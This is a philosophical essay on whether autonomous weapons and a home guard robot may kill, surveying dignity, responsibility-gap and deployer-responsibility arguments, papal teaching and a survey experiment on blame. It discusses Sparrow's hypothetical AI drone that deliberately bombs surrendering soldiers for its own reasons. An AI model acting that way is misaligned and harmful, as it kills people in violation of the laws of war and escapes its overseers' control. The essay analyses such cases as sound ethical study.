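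A machine that always gave the right answer might still have none of these. Eggert discusses a variation on John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone in a closed room receives descriptions of moral problems and looks up the answers in a rulebook. The answers may all be right even though the procedure doesn't require anyone to understand them. Eggert replies that complying with a duty means knowingly doing what morality requires, aware of the alternatives one is rejecting.

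Eggert also thinks that some decisions ought to be difficult. An engineer who turned the trolley and felt nothing about the workman would, on most views, have made the right choice, but would have missed that the workman's death was a real loss. She does not claim that every decision calls for moral receptiveness. Sorting recycling does not, but a defendant awaiting sentence may have good reason to want a judge who has it. She leaves open where the line falls, but suggests that receptiveness matters most when someone must override the rights of innocent people to prevent a greater evil.

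If she is right about that, her account is a stronger objection to a machine at the trolley switch than to the robot in the hallway. A parent who shoots an armed man about to murder a child does not face a moral dilemma. The parent may feel horror afterwards, but a parent who felt no conflict when firing would not have overlooked any moral consideration.

In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Alex Leveringhaus emphasises the freedom not to fire. A soldier may be fully entitled to shoot an enemy and still decide not to, perhaps out of pity. An autonomous weapon fires once its conditions are met. Its programmers could add conditions for holding fire, but the weapon would then only be following a longer list of conditions. Leveringhaus concludes that humans should keep this choice. Soldiers do sometimes spare enemies they could lawfully kill, though how often they do so is an empirical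 question.

The freedom not to kill is most valuable when killing is permitted but not urgent, as when an enemy soldier is asleep. It is much less valuable when an intruder will murder a child unless the parent shoots. It also carries a risk, because a soldier who is free to spare an enemy when expected to kill him is equally free to shoot a prisoner.

### The dignity objection

According to the dignity objection, killing someone on a machine's decision wrongs him even if he is liable to be killed. Aaron Johnson, a roboticist, and Sidney Axinn, a philosopher, made this objection in 2013 by comparing an autonomous weapon to a mousetrap. They argued that a trap is good enough for a mouse but not for a human being, who has dignity, and that a robot has no more concern for dignity or military honour than a trap does.

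The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that lawful killing requires human judgement. According to Skerker and colleagues, he thinks machines cannot apply morally rich laws because legislators design such laws for people to interpret. He also holds that due process includes the right to question whether a rule fits one's case and to appeal to another person's understanding. This is a strong argument against a machine that passes sentence, but a weaker one against a machine that repels an attack. The parent defending a family doesn't need to give the intruder a hearing either, because defensive killing is not a punishment, as McMahan's distinction between liability and desert implies.

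Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, took up the objection in 2013 as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He thought that killing people by machine treats them as interchangeable objects or mere data. He also pointed out that the victims have nobody to plead with. A person facing a soldier can at least hope for mercy. *The machines must not choose who dies*, an August 2026 post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes the related complaint that the person who authorises such a weapon never has to confront the killing directly.

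The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow developed the most careful version of this view in 2016. He drew on Thomas Nagel's argument, in the essay *War and Massacre*, that even hostile acts should express a relationship between persons. Sparrow takes this to mean that an attacker must acknowledge whatever makes the target legitimate, such as being an enemy soldier. He argues that an autonomous weapon can't do this because it is not a moral agent. Its choice of target also comes between the victim and the person who launched it, so that in a sense no one decides whether the victim should live or die, which Sparrow calls profoundly disrespectful.

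Skerker and colleagues point out that Sparrow himself doubts a machine can come between two people in this way unless it is a moral agent. A rifle does not sever the relationship between a sniper and his victim, because it makes no choices of its own. But if the machine were a moral agent, it could acknowledge the victim's status itself. Sparrow therefore needs machines that choose enough to displace the human but not enough to count as moral agents. Such machines seem possible, but he has to explain why such limited choice breaks the relationship.

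### What soldiers concede to each other

Skerker and colleagues believe that Sparrow has noticed a real wrong but not its source. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the traditional doctrine that soldiers on both sides may kill each other if they follow the rules of war. They explain it by comparing soldiers with police. People have a duty to support just institutions, and supporting the police includes giving up some rights against them, so an officer who follows the rules when arresting a suspect does not wrong him. The same applies to tourists, who must obey the local police.

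In wartime, they argue, soldiers owe something similar to enemy soldiers, who are protecting their own people. By taking on the role, a soldier gives up his right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers and in return gains permission to target them. He does not give up his right to life altogether, because that would permit anyone to kill him. Enemy soldiers would still wrong him if they killed him wantonly or made him suffer needlessly.

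A soldier can make this concession only to someone capable of bearing duties. Such a person must be able to respond to reasons and be morally mature, which includes having interests of their own and knowing when to restrain them for other people's sake. The three philosophers think we grasp the value of another person's life through our own, because we have projects that matter to us and know that we will die. They do not believe a machine could do this. Soldiers therefore cannot concede anything to a machine, just as they cannot to a trained dog or a child.

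An officer also cannot pass his own permission to kill on to the machine. A client who lets her accountant see her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon therefore breaks the bargain between the two sides. A soldier wounded by the weapon can reasonably resent that officer, although he could not reasonably resent an enemy who had shot him. Ordinary long-range weapons do not have this problem. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he chooses the targets and can understand what he is doing. The argument does not require most soldiers to have good motives, because it concerns what the killer is capable of.

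One objection is a dilemma. If the machine is simple, it is only a tool and the officer kills with it. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers can concede their rights to it after all. The three philosophers accept that a simple machine is only a tool, but deny that following the rules requires moral agency. Soldiers break the rules partly because they mistake a camera for a gun or react a moment too late. A machine that made fewer such mistakes could obey the rules better than soldiers do without making moral judgements.

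Their concession about simple machines weakens their argument considerably. The weapons that Sari describes and the guard robot both match sensor data to a profile. If they count as simple, the argument does not apply to them. It would also be strange for a soldier to have a grievance against an officer who sent a discriminating machine, but not against one who sent a crude machine that was more likely to shoot him after he surrendered.

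The argument also depends on the moral equality of combatants, which McMahan rejects because he thinks soldiers who fight justly have done nothing to become liable. Skerker and colleagues aim to explain why autonomous weapons horrify people, not to persuade him. They suggest that anyone who accepts the doctrine will feel the horror whether or not the doctrine is true, but that would not show that the horror is justified. One of the three admits that death by robot seems no worse to them than death by terrorist. The three take no position on whether the objection outweighs the good such weapons might do.

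In any case, the argument does not apply to a parent defending a child from an intruder, because the parent and the intruder have made no bargain. By threatening the child, the intruder lost his right not to be killed, which is why even a stranger may shoot him. He did not give up that right only to a particular kind of killer, so he cannot object that his killer is not a moral agent.

### The encyclical and the Holy See's paper

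The most prominent religious statement of the view is in *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) of May 2026. Leo considers the suggestion that "artificial moral agents" could tell right from wrong more consistently than people. He replies in paragraph 198 that moral judgement is more than calculation, since it involves "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person". He concludes that it is not permissible to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. The passage combines the two kinds of argument, because conscience and responsibility are qualities of the killer and recognition is something the victim might be owed.

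Leo is writing about war here, but his conclusion is not limited to war and would seem to rule out the guard robot too. In the same paragraph he encourages developers to instil values and sound judgement in AI systems as far as possible, so that people can better listen to their own consciences. But he denies that any amount of this would entitle a machine to make the final decision.

The encyclical also restricts killing by humans. Leo rejects just war theory in paragraph 192, and even in legitimate self-defence he permits armed force only as a last resort. He adds that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable, because war is inhuman whoever wages it. A human soldier in a war of conquest therefore also does wrong. These paragraphs are about nations, but the Catechism allows a parent to defend a child. Catholic teaching thus permits humans to kill only in narrow circumstances, and Leo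 does not allow machines to kill even then.

Leo then sets conditions for any military use of AI. The people who design, train, authorise and use it must remain accountable, and others must be able to reconstruct how it reached a decision. Speed must never be the most important consideration in an irreversible choice. Soldiers must not confuse combatants with civilians. He also warns that attacking people without seeing their faces lowers the moral threshold of conflict. This concern applies to howitzers as much as to robots.

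The Holy See, the Pope's government and diplomatic service, has made the same argument at the UN. In February, its representative told delegates that human moral judgement disappears when autonomous weapons become the combatants (Crux, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*, 2026). In late May, Human Rights Watch asked undecided governments to take the encyclical into account and said that 130 states favoured a binding instrument (*Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war*, 2026).

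In October the Pope told a Vatican conference that machines are "tools, not persons" (Constantin, 2026, *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*). If a tool makes no decisions, he is most likely blaming people for ceasing to make them. He opposed giving AI systems legal personality because this might conceal human responsibility and leave injured people facing a faceless entity, according to El Diario de Sonora's *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales* (2026).

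The Holy See then sent a position paper, dated 19 November, to the Review Conference in Geneva. In *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, Payne quotes its claim that machines "can make only calculations" and its warning that delegation separates decision-makers from the human toll of war. Vatican News reports its further argument that a weapon's compliance with the laws of war does not settle the prior question of whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all. The Holy See supports this with the Martens clause, a provision of those laws under which the dictates of the public conscience apply where no specific rule does. It adds that judging proportionality requires good faith and prudence, which it regards as uniquely human virtues.

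The paper proposes banning weapons that select people as targets and weapons likely to cause incidental casualties. It also demands that human supervisors have a real chance to refuse an attack. The Holy See does not count supervision as control if events move too fast for that, so by this standard the parent asleep upstairs does not control the guard robot.

Sparrow's argument, like the appeal to public conscience, is weakened by relying partly on surveys of public feeling. Skerker and colleagues do not dismiss such surveys, but they insist on examining the feeling critically before treating it as proof that a weapon is evil in itself. Their caution seems right, since people have recoiled from practices that turned out to be harmless, but widespread revulsion is still a good reason to look for a moral difference between the robot and the parent.

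### Weapons that recognise nobody

Bombs, shells and bullets do not recognise the people they kill. If respect for a person's dignity required the weapon to recognise that person, every killing at a distance would violate it, including the parent's shot. The requirement must therefore apply to someone who uses the weapon. But an artillery crew firing at a position beyond the horizon may know only that the people there belong to the enemy. The crew do not look anyone in the eye, and nobody under the shells can plead with them. Whoever laid a mine may be hundreds of miles away when it explodes.

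The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that people use the word "dignity" too loosely, and that autonomous weapons do not threaten dignity more than other lethal weapons do. He thinks it hardly matters to people living in fear of air attack whether the bomber has a crew. Ariadna Pop, writing for the Red Cross's blog in 2018, doubted that a machine's killing must lack human deliberation, because people can deliberate when they program the weapon, usually with more time and less to fear than a soldier under fire.

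Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, has advised her allies not to rely mainly on the argument that these weapons violate human dignity, because "dignity" has several meanings and many other weapons and practices also violate it. She considers it safer to argue from the laws of war and the need for human control. People who don't object to the weapons could reject the dignity argument because it suits them, but Sharkey has reason to want it to succeed.

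Skerker and colleagues read Nagel as mainly concerned with why a person comes under attack. An army respects an enemy when it targets him for something he chose to do, such as taking up arms, and disrespects him when it attacks him for his ethnic group or for being in the wrong place. An attack by a discriminating machine might therefore be even more respectful than a barrage, since it could meet this requirement where a barrage often would not. Sparrow replies that a weapon can be evil in itself however many bystanders it spares. Skerker and colleagues find this unconvincing because the usual examples of such weapons, including poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do.

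The best reply to all these critics is that an autonomous weapon selects the person it kills, which bombs and bullets never do, however far they travel. A sniper picks out the person he kills, and the bullet only goes where he sent it. When the guard robot shoots the stranger, the robot has picked him out from the people in the room, and no person has judged that this man may die. The reply also partly answers Pop, because the programmers deliberated about a type of person and never about the stranger.

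The reply clearly distinguishes the robot from a rifle. It works less well for artillery and mines, since nobody picks out their individual victims either. A defender of the dignity objection could say that an artillery crew makes a judgement about a place without singling out the people who die there, whereas the robot does single someone out, which calls for judgement about that individual. This has some force, but a soldier in a trench would hardly feel more respected by random shelling than by a weapon that would spare him if he raised his hands.

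A machine's lack of judgement matters more when its programmers have left more open to interpretation. A weapon programmed to attack tanks of a certain model only has to settle a question of fact. An instruction to shoot anyone who is about to kill a child leaves far more to interpretation, since a man who seems to be holding a gun might be a burglar, a policeman or an uncle with a toy. The dignity objection is therefore stronger against weapons with vague instructions. These weapons are also the most likely to shoot the wrong person, so it is easy to mistake a worry about accuracy for one about dignity.

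### Whether the robot wrongs the intruder

Suppose the robot correctly judges that the intruder is sane, means to murder the child, and can be stopped only by being shot. The intruder is then liable to be killed, and his only possible complaint is the dignity objection.

An intruder killed by a machine might complain that nobody considered him as a person before he died. But a parent who fires in terror does not consider him either, and few people would say that the parent wrongs him. Skerker and colleagues would answer that the parent at least had the capacity to do so. It is hard to see how the intruder benefits from a capacity that the parent has no time to use. A killer's moral agency can matter to the victim when it might change what happens to him, but here it could not.

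The loss of a chance of mercy is a more serious complaint. Nobody owes the intruder mercy, but people can have a legitimate interest in the chance to receive something they aren't owed. A prisoner who is legally barred from petitioning for clemency seems to have a grievance even if no governor would have granted it. But the intruder doesn't need mercy to survive, because he can drop the gun. The condition of necessity then forbids the robot to fire, just as it forbids the parent. A robot that couldn't recognise a surrender would wrong him by killing him needlessly, but engineers could in principle correct this fault.

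If Germany's constitutional court was right about hijackers, the robot does not necessarily treat the intruder as an object either. The parent has set it to respond to the intruder's own choice, and it ignores the babysitter, who has made no such choice. A mousetrap does not distinguish between mice in this way. The robot does not understand responsibility, but it is carrying out the instruction of a parent who does.

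The robot does not seem to wrong a fully liable intruder in any way that the parent would not. This does not affect the argument about the killer's reasons, which never depended on the intruder having a complaint. Someone who accepts premise 1 can still hold that the rescue was morally worse because no one was acting at that moment to save the child.

The dignity objection has more force if a villain has drugged the intruder and, as McMahan thinks, the intruder keeps his right not to be killed. Eggert thinks moral receptiveness matters most in this kind of case. The man might reasonably want whoever kills him to know that he is innocent and to regret killing him. The parent could do both, and might later apologise to the man's family, but the robot could do none of these things.

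It is also unclear who would be committing the wrong. Violating a right is usually understood as breaching a duty, and the robot has no duties. Eggert considers whether its victims are simply unlucky, like people caught in a landslide, but finds this inadequate because innocent victims should have a claim to compensation. Thomson's view of the falling man would help only if it also covered things that cannot have duties. A simpler answer, in most cases, is that if the drugged man is wronged, he is wronged by the people who designed the robot and switched it on.

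## The view that someone must be answerable for each killing

A parent who has shot an intruder can explain the decision to the police, and a court can judge the explanation. If the dead man turns out to be a neighbour with a torch, the parent can apologise to his family, pay them compensation or go to prison. The guard robot can do none of these things. Its makers can produce its records, but it has no decision of its own to defend, and nobody can punish it.

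Most people would see the lack of anyone to answer for the death as a drawback of machine killing. On a stronger view, a killing is permissible only if someone can answer for it, so using a weapon that leaves nobody to answer is wrong even if it never kills the wrong person. Someone who sees answerability only as a remedy for when things go wrong could accept such a weapon as long as nothing did.

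Sparrow (2007) gives the best-known defence of the stronger view in *Killer Robots*. He thinks respect for even our enemies requires someone to take responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that otherwise we treat them like vermin. He also thinks their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. He adds that the rules of war presuppose people who can answer for breaking them, and that armies would behave disastrously if courts had nobody to prosecute. He thinks anti-personnel mines already fail this test because nobody takes responsibility for who treads on them.

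Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, distinguishes being answerable for a death, which involves having to explain and perhaps apologise, from being blameworthy for it. A surgeon whose patient dies in a well-performed operation owes the family an explanation but is not to blame. Sparrow asks who should stand trial, so he wants someone to blame. Yet some of his reasons, such as the relatives' claim to an explanation, require only that someone be answerable.

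### Who should stand trial

Sparrow imagines a drone, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The drone knows what it is doing and has not malfunctioned. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners or to frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

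Sparrow considers the programmers first. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the drone could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes over responsibility. More importantly, a system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. He thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

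The next candidate is the officer who sent the drone, whom armies prefer to hold responsible. An artillery officer accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow agrees that this is the right model if a weapon is merely unpredictable. But armies want autonomous weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably than shells, and such weapons do so by choosing targets themselves. The officer's orders influence that choice but do not determine it. Sparrow argues that the more the machine makes the choice itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

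That leaves the machine. Sparrow holds that a being can be morally responsible only if it makes sense to punish or reward it, and that punishment requires suffering. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would not satisfy a grieving relative unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to pity. If it did, it would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then be as serious as sending a human soldier, and armies would lose one of their main reasons for building it. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, goes further and argues that creating such beings to kill and die in war would be unacceptably cruel.

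Sparrow uses child soldiers to explain how a machine could be independent enough to relieve the officer of blame without being able to bear the blame itself. A child with a rifle makes real choices, so the adult who gave the order does not fully control what happens. But the child does not understand the moral side of killing well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow notes that a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, so his complaint is not that children are unreliable.

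A responsibility gap is a wrongful death for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The term goes back to a 2004 essay by Andreas Matthias. Sparrow concludes that an army using sufficiently autonomous weapons must either leave such gaps, which is unjust to the victims, or punish officers for things they did not control.

An obvious reply to the comparison with child soldiers is that we do blame the adults who send children into battle. But we blame them mainly for what they do to the children, and for sending anyone so unfit to fight. Neither reason would apply to someone who deployed a machine that felt nothing and fought well.

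Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He accepted in 2007 that the autonomous weapons of the time were like other long-range weapons that can go astray. He finds a gap in responsibility only when a machine has something like goals of its own and can revise them. The guard robot compares people with a stored profile, so on his account it is still like those long-range weapons, and the parent who installed it remains responsible.

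### Responsibility for taking a risk

Himmelreich argues that the officer does have control. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order that would reliably bring it about, and if it would not happen without that order. An officer who tells a drone to bomb a particular building at a particular time controls whether the building is bombed. An officer who tells it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets controls whether people there face the risk of being bombed, but not which targets the drone hits, because in slightly different conditions it would have hit others, or none.

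Three claims then conflict: the officer does not control the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the officer is responsible for that bombing. Some philosophers reject the first by defining control more loosely. Others reject the second, for example because they think people can be responsible for anything that traces back to a choice they made earlier. Himmelreich rejects the third, saying that the officer is, strictly speaking, responsible for the risk.

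Himmelreich supports this with a good example. A killer has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. He does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that. The killer means harm and the officer may not, so Himmelreich adds a second example, in which a mountain rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one of the rangers die. The leader has to answer for taking the risk, and may owe the families an apology, even if the decision was right.

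Sparrow's best answer is that if sending the drone was a reasonable risk, the officer can explain the decision to the relatives and apologise, but nobody is guilty of massacring men who had surrendered. A human pilot would have been guilty, because the pilot would have chosen to kill them. Himmelreich has therefore shown that someone is answerable, but not that someone is always to blame.

A stronger reply is that the weapon's unpredictability is itself a reason to blame the officer. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, argues that people who deploy such a weapon know it is likely to do things they have not foreseen, and choose to expose others to that danger. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that using an opaque system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability is dangerous.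 In their example, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat. The mistake does no harm if a guard checks the video, but it may kill someone if the system controls a gun. The users may have been unable to take precautions against the mistake because they did not know what kinds of mistake the system could make.

On this view, an officer who can't say how a weapon might fail has a reason not to use it, so this ignorance makes the officer more to blame for using it. This seems right about unreliable weapons, but it doesn't identify anyone to blame when a reliable one makes a mistake. If a drone makes fewer mistakes than soldiers would, and its makers have tested it thoroughly, using it may not be reckless, and there may be nobody to blame for the mistakes that remain. Responsibility gaps are therefore most likely with the weapons that are most reasonable to use.

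### Sharing responsibility and accepting it in advance

It may be a mistake to look for one culprit. Soldiers fight for the ends of a political community, and armies already divide responsibility among those who shoot, those who give orders and those who supply the weapons. A wrongful death may result from several small faults, none of them as bad as murder. For example, an engineer skips a test, a ministry hurries the purchase and an officer does not read the manual.

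Sharing responsibility does not help if everyone did their job properly, because there is then no fault to share. Someone could still accept responsibility in advance. Eggert considers users who sign a commitment to answer for whatever their machines do, perhaps because they expect to benefit from the machines. In another version, a person of high enough rank accepts responsibility for anything the machine does.

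Sparrow would say this is the unfairness he fears. A guarantor can take on a friend's debt, but an innocent person who volunteered to serve a murderer's sentence would not become guilty, and justice would not be done. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* reports that the philosopher John Danaher has further doubts about making commanders answer for robots. The punishment might not match what anyone deserves, and the rule might discourage people from developing useful machines. The rule would also be hard to apply to organisations without a clear chain of command.

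Accepting responsibility works much better for compensation than for blame. Leveringhaus cites Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base without permission and shot Afghan civilians. The United States paid their families, although he had acted outside the chain of command. Eggert points out that people who are not morally responsible can still owe compensation because they caused a harm, benefited from an injustice or belong to a particular community. A government could therefore compensate the family of someone a machine wrongly killed, even if nobody deserved punishment.

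### Blameless accidents

Wars fought by humans already involve wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame. For example, a pilot might bomb a school because careful intelligence officers had good reason to think it was a barracks. Eggert observes that many soldiers have at least a partial excuse for the threats they pose, because they know little or act under duress. If such deaths do not make it wrong to send soldiers, it is unclear why they should make it wrong to send machines.

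Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, and calls them regrettable failures to live up to the principles of just war. He objects to a weapon whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. This distinction is fair, but it makes his argument depend on how often no one can be held responsible. If nine in ten of a weapon's wrongful killings come from careless orders or skipped tests, someone is usually to blame, and his objection does not apply to that weapon. Nobody could know this about a weapon without examining how people build and use it.

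He could reply that the two kinds of case differ in another way. No agent does anything wicked when the pilot bombs the school by mistake, but the drone deliberately bombs the surrendering soldiers, which would be murder if a person did it, even though there is no murderer. Some people will find this much worse than an accident. Others will say that without a moral agent there was no wicked deed, only a terrible accident with a complicated cause.

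### Whether a machine can violate a right

That disagreement leads back to the question of how a machine with no duties can violate anyone's rights, which Eggert calls the puzzle of agency without duties. In most cases, whoever designed the weapon badly or used it carelessly is responsible for the wrong. The puzzle arises only when a machine kills an innocent person even though everyone took proper care.

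Eggert finds none of three responses satisfactory. One treats the victims as merely unlucky, which would leave them without the redress they are owed. Another extends Thomson's view of the falling man to machines. This would give the victims a claim to redress, but it would require a new category of agent that can breach duties but not fulfil them, and it is difficult to see what a duty would be for such an agent.

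The third response is to build machines that behave as though they had duties, for example by strictly following a rule against killing civilians. Eggert objects that following a rulebook is not the same as complying with a duty. This seems correct, though the difference may not matter to a civilian whom the rule protects. A more serious difficulty is that the response does not account for what has happened when the rule fails and the weapon kills the civilian anyway.

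A better response may be that whoever exposes others to a deadly risk for some benefit has a duty to compensate for the losses, however careful everyone was. The victim's family would then have a claim against the deployer from the moment of the death, even though the deployer did nothing wrong by taking the risk. This response gives up the idea that the machine violated a right but keeps most of that idea's appeal.

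### Fewer deaths or more redress

Eggert thinks that putting wrongs right has value, and that this counts against handing lethal decisions to machines if doing so makes redress harder. But securing redress may conflict with saving lives. Suppose an army has to clear gunmen from a town. If it sends soldiers, they will wrongly kill ten civilians, but someone will be answerable for each death, so courts can punish the guilty and the families can hear an explanation. If it sends machines, they will wrongly kill six civilians, and nobody will be answerable for any of those deaths.

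Anyone who thinks someone must always be answerable for a killing would have to send the soldiers, and four more people would die so that all ten families could have redress. Eggert thinks this preference would be "fetishistic". Redress matters because people have rights not to be killed, so it makes little sense to let more people be killed to secure it. A civilian in the town who didn't know who would die would surely choose the machines.

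Eggert does not settle how much weight redress should have, but suspects it varies from case to case. The choice would be harder if machines killed nine people where soldiers would have killed ten, or if the machines' victims got neither compensation nor an explanation. Eggert also notes that machines may kill different people than soldiers would have, so some of the six might have survived if the army had sent soldiers.

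Sparrow's point about prosecution also bears on the example, because fear of punishment is one reason officers take care. If nobody ever had to answer for the machines, officers might use them more carelessly, and six deaths might become twelve. This is a reason to keep someone answerable in order to prevent deaths, but it does not support the claim that answerability matters more than the lives lost to preserve it.

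### Whom people actually blame

Danaher warns of a "retribution gap". People want to punish someone for a terrible harm, and if nobody deserves punishment, they may punish a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. Officers and manufacturers could also encourage the public to blame the machine. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing danger of military AI to be that commanders will similarly use machines as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement.

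Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how people react to a case modelled on Sparrow's. They recruited 398 people online and analysed the answers of 307, after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. About half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced man called Woods, and the rest that it was EMEX2, an AI system able to make its own decisions. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how wrong the bombing was, how far the pilot and the general had each caused the deaths, and how far each was morally responsible.

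People thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the machine less morally responsible than the human pilot, but they did not find the idea of blaming it absurd, although Sparrow had expected them to. The machine's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. People also held the general more responsible when he had sent the machine instead of the pilot.

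The table gives the size of these differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A difference of 0.8 is usually considered large. The overall figures and those for the pair come from Kneer and Christen's 2023 draft of the paper.

| Country | Participants | Human pilot more responsible than machine | General more responsible for sending machine | Difference for pilot and general together (not significant) |
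|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| All | 307 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

The last column suggests that people do not see a gap. They assign about as much responsibility in total when the pilot is a machine as when it is human, but move some of it from the pilot to the general. Kneer and Christen remark that people partly exculpate commanders who work with machines, but their results show the opposite. The general who sent the machine did, however, get less of the blame than the human pilot. Kneer and Christen also cite a 2022 finding by Feier and colleagues that superiors escape punishment more easily when they delegate to machines than to people. That seems to conflict with the ratings of the general, although judging someone responsible is not the same as punishing him.

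The experiment used one story and recruited internet users in three rich democracies, each of whom read only one version. Kneer and Christen suggest repeating it with people who judge both versions, since this tends to reduce bias. Even a perfect replication would not refute Sparrow's claim that blaming the general is unfair, because it would show only what people think. If Sparrow is right, the results are alarming, because they suggest that the public would blame officers unjustly. If Himmelreich is right, the results are partly reassuring, but the participants' readiness to blame a machine is not, since hardly any philosopher defends it.

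### Justified killings and mistaken ones

Sparrow is inconsistent about which killings his condition covers. He says that someone must be responsible for *each* death in war, but when he states the dilemma about officers, he mentions only enemies who are killed unjustly. The difference is crucial for the guard robot. If it correctly shoots a man who is about to murder a child, and nothing milder would have stopped him, nobody is to blame because no wrong was done.

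Leveringhaus argues that the condition that someone must be answerable for each killing fails in such cases. According to one tradition, derived from Thomas Aquinas, whether a killing is permissible depends on the killer's intentions. According to another, it depends on whether the target is liable to be killed, so even a killer that cannot be held responsible may kill a liable target. McMahan's account of the intruder belongs to the second tradition, so whether the shot is permissible does not depend on anyone's being able to answer for it.

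A more modest requirement does apply to justified killings, which is that someone must be able to explain to the police why the killing happened. The police do not know that it was justified until they have investigated it. They can question a parent who fired. If the robot fired, they can ask the parent what its instructions were, ask its makers how it applied them, and look at its recordings. This evidence may be better than a terrified parent's memory, or much worse if the software is so opaque that nobody can reconstruct why it fired. This is a reason to forbid weapons whose decisions nobody can reconstruct, but not autonomous weapons in general.

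Redress can also matter when a killing is justified as the lesser evil. The family of the workman on the side track may be owed an explanation and compensation even if the engineer was right to turn the trolley. If a machine had turned it, its deployer or the state could provide both, even if neither was guilty of anything.

Blame becomes an issue only when the killing is wrong. Suppose the robot shoots the teenager who climbed in to fetch a ball. If the parent knew that the robot sometimes mistook children for burglars, the parent is to blame, and has less of an excuse than someone who fired in terror, because the parent had months to think about it. If the parent and the makers took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame. But the same could be true if the parent had shot the teenager after checking as carefully as anyone could in the dark.

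The argument is therefore strongest against a machine that kills wrongly when a person who did the same would have been guilty and no human fault explains what the machine did. Sparrow's drone fits this description, but the guard robot, on the whole, does not. Even in the drone's case, the lack of anyone to blame is a reason not to deploy it, but saving enough innocent lives could outweigh that reason.

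## The view that the person who deploys the machine does the killing

Sparrow's drone leaves nobody to blame only if the drone itself decided to bomb. Some philosophers deny that it did. They think a machine without moral agency makes no moral decisions, so the people who built and activated it do the killing, and any justification must be theirs too. On this view, the parent who installed the guard robot used it to defend the child, as another parent might use a pistol. Leveringhaus (2018), in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, describes such weapons as carrying out targeting decisions made by their human programmers. He still objects to them because no human can hold fire at the last moment.

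### Robillard's dilemma

The philosopher Michael Robillard gives the main argument for the view in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017). He thinks it is incoherent to imagine, as Sparrow and others do, a weapon that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. If the weapon is a genuine agent, it is responsible for its own decisions, as a soldier would be. It would also have rights, or at least interests, so reprogramming it or making it fight could seriously wrong it. If it is not an agent, it decides nothing, and the people who designed, deployed and used it are responsible. How responsible each of them is depends on what they knew or should have known, and on whether they could have acted differently.

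In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), Robillard compares the software to an office full of workers following the same procedure. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether the software or the workers carry it out, and concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". In *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (2025), he predicts that no program will ever be conscious, and describes artificial intelligence as the joint intentions of its programmers in physical form.

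The comparison with an office is not quite fair, because a clerk handed a photograph of a child with a toy gun could refuse to pass it on, whereas the software contains nobody who could refuse. Robillard could reply that this makes the software a worse procedure, but still just as much the work of the people who wrote it. That seems right, but it means the difference between clerks and software has some moral importance.

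The dilemma's more serious flaw is that it treats making choices, having interests and being responsible as inseparable. A dog makes choices and can suffer, but it isn't morally responsible for biting anyone. Whether or not we define "agent" to require responsibility, something can make choices without being responsible for them. Skerker and colleagues put advanced weapons in this category, arguing that such a weapon does enough of the choosing that the officer who deployed it no longer counts as having targeted the victim.

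### Guard dogs and soldiers

The dog is a problem for Robillard's argument but supports his conclusion. Suppose the parent has no robot but sets a trained dog on the intruder, and the intruder dies. The dog chose when to leap and where to bite. But it would be absurd to ask whether the dog had a justification, and nobody would accept the parent's claim to have killed no one. The dog cannot recognise moral reasons, so only the parent could have been justified or unjustified in the killing.

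An officer who orders a soldier to kill is responsible for the order, but the soldier also kills and needs his own justification. The soldier must refuse to kill someone who has surrendered, whatever the officer believes. An officer who wants someone dead therefore has to find a soldier willing to do it, while someone who releases a dog or activates a robot needs nobody else's cooperation at that point. This is a disadvantage of machines, but it makes it clearer that the deployer does the killing.

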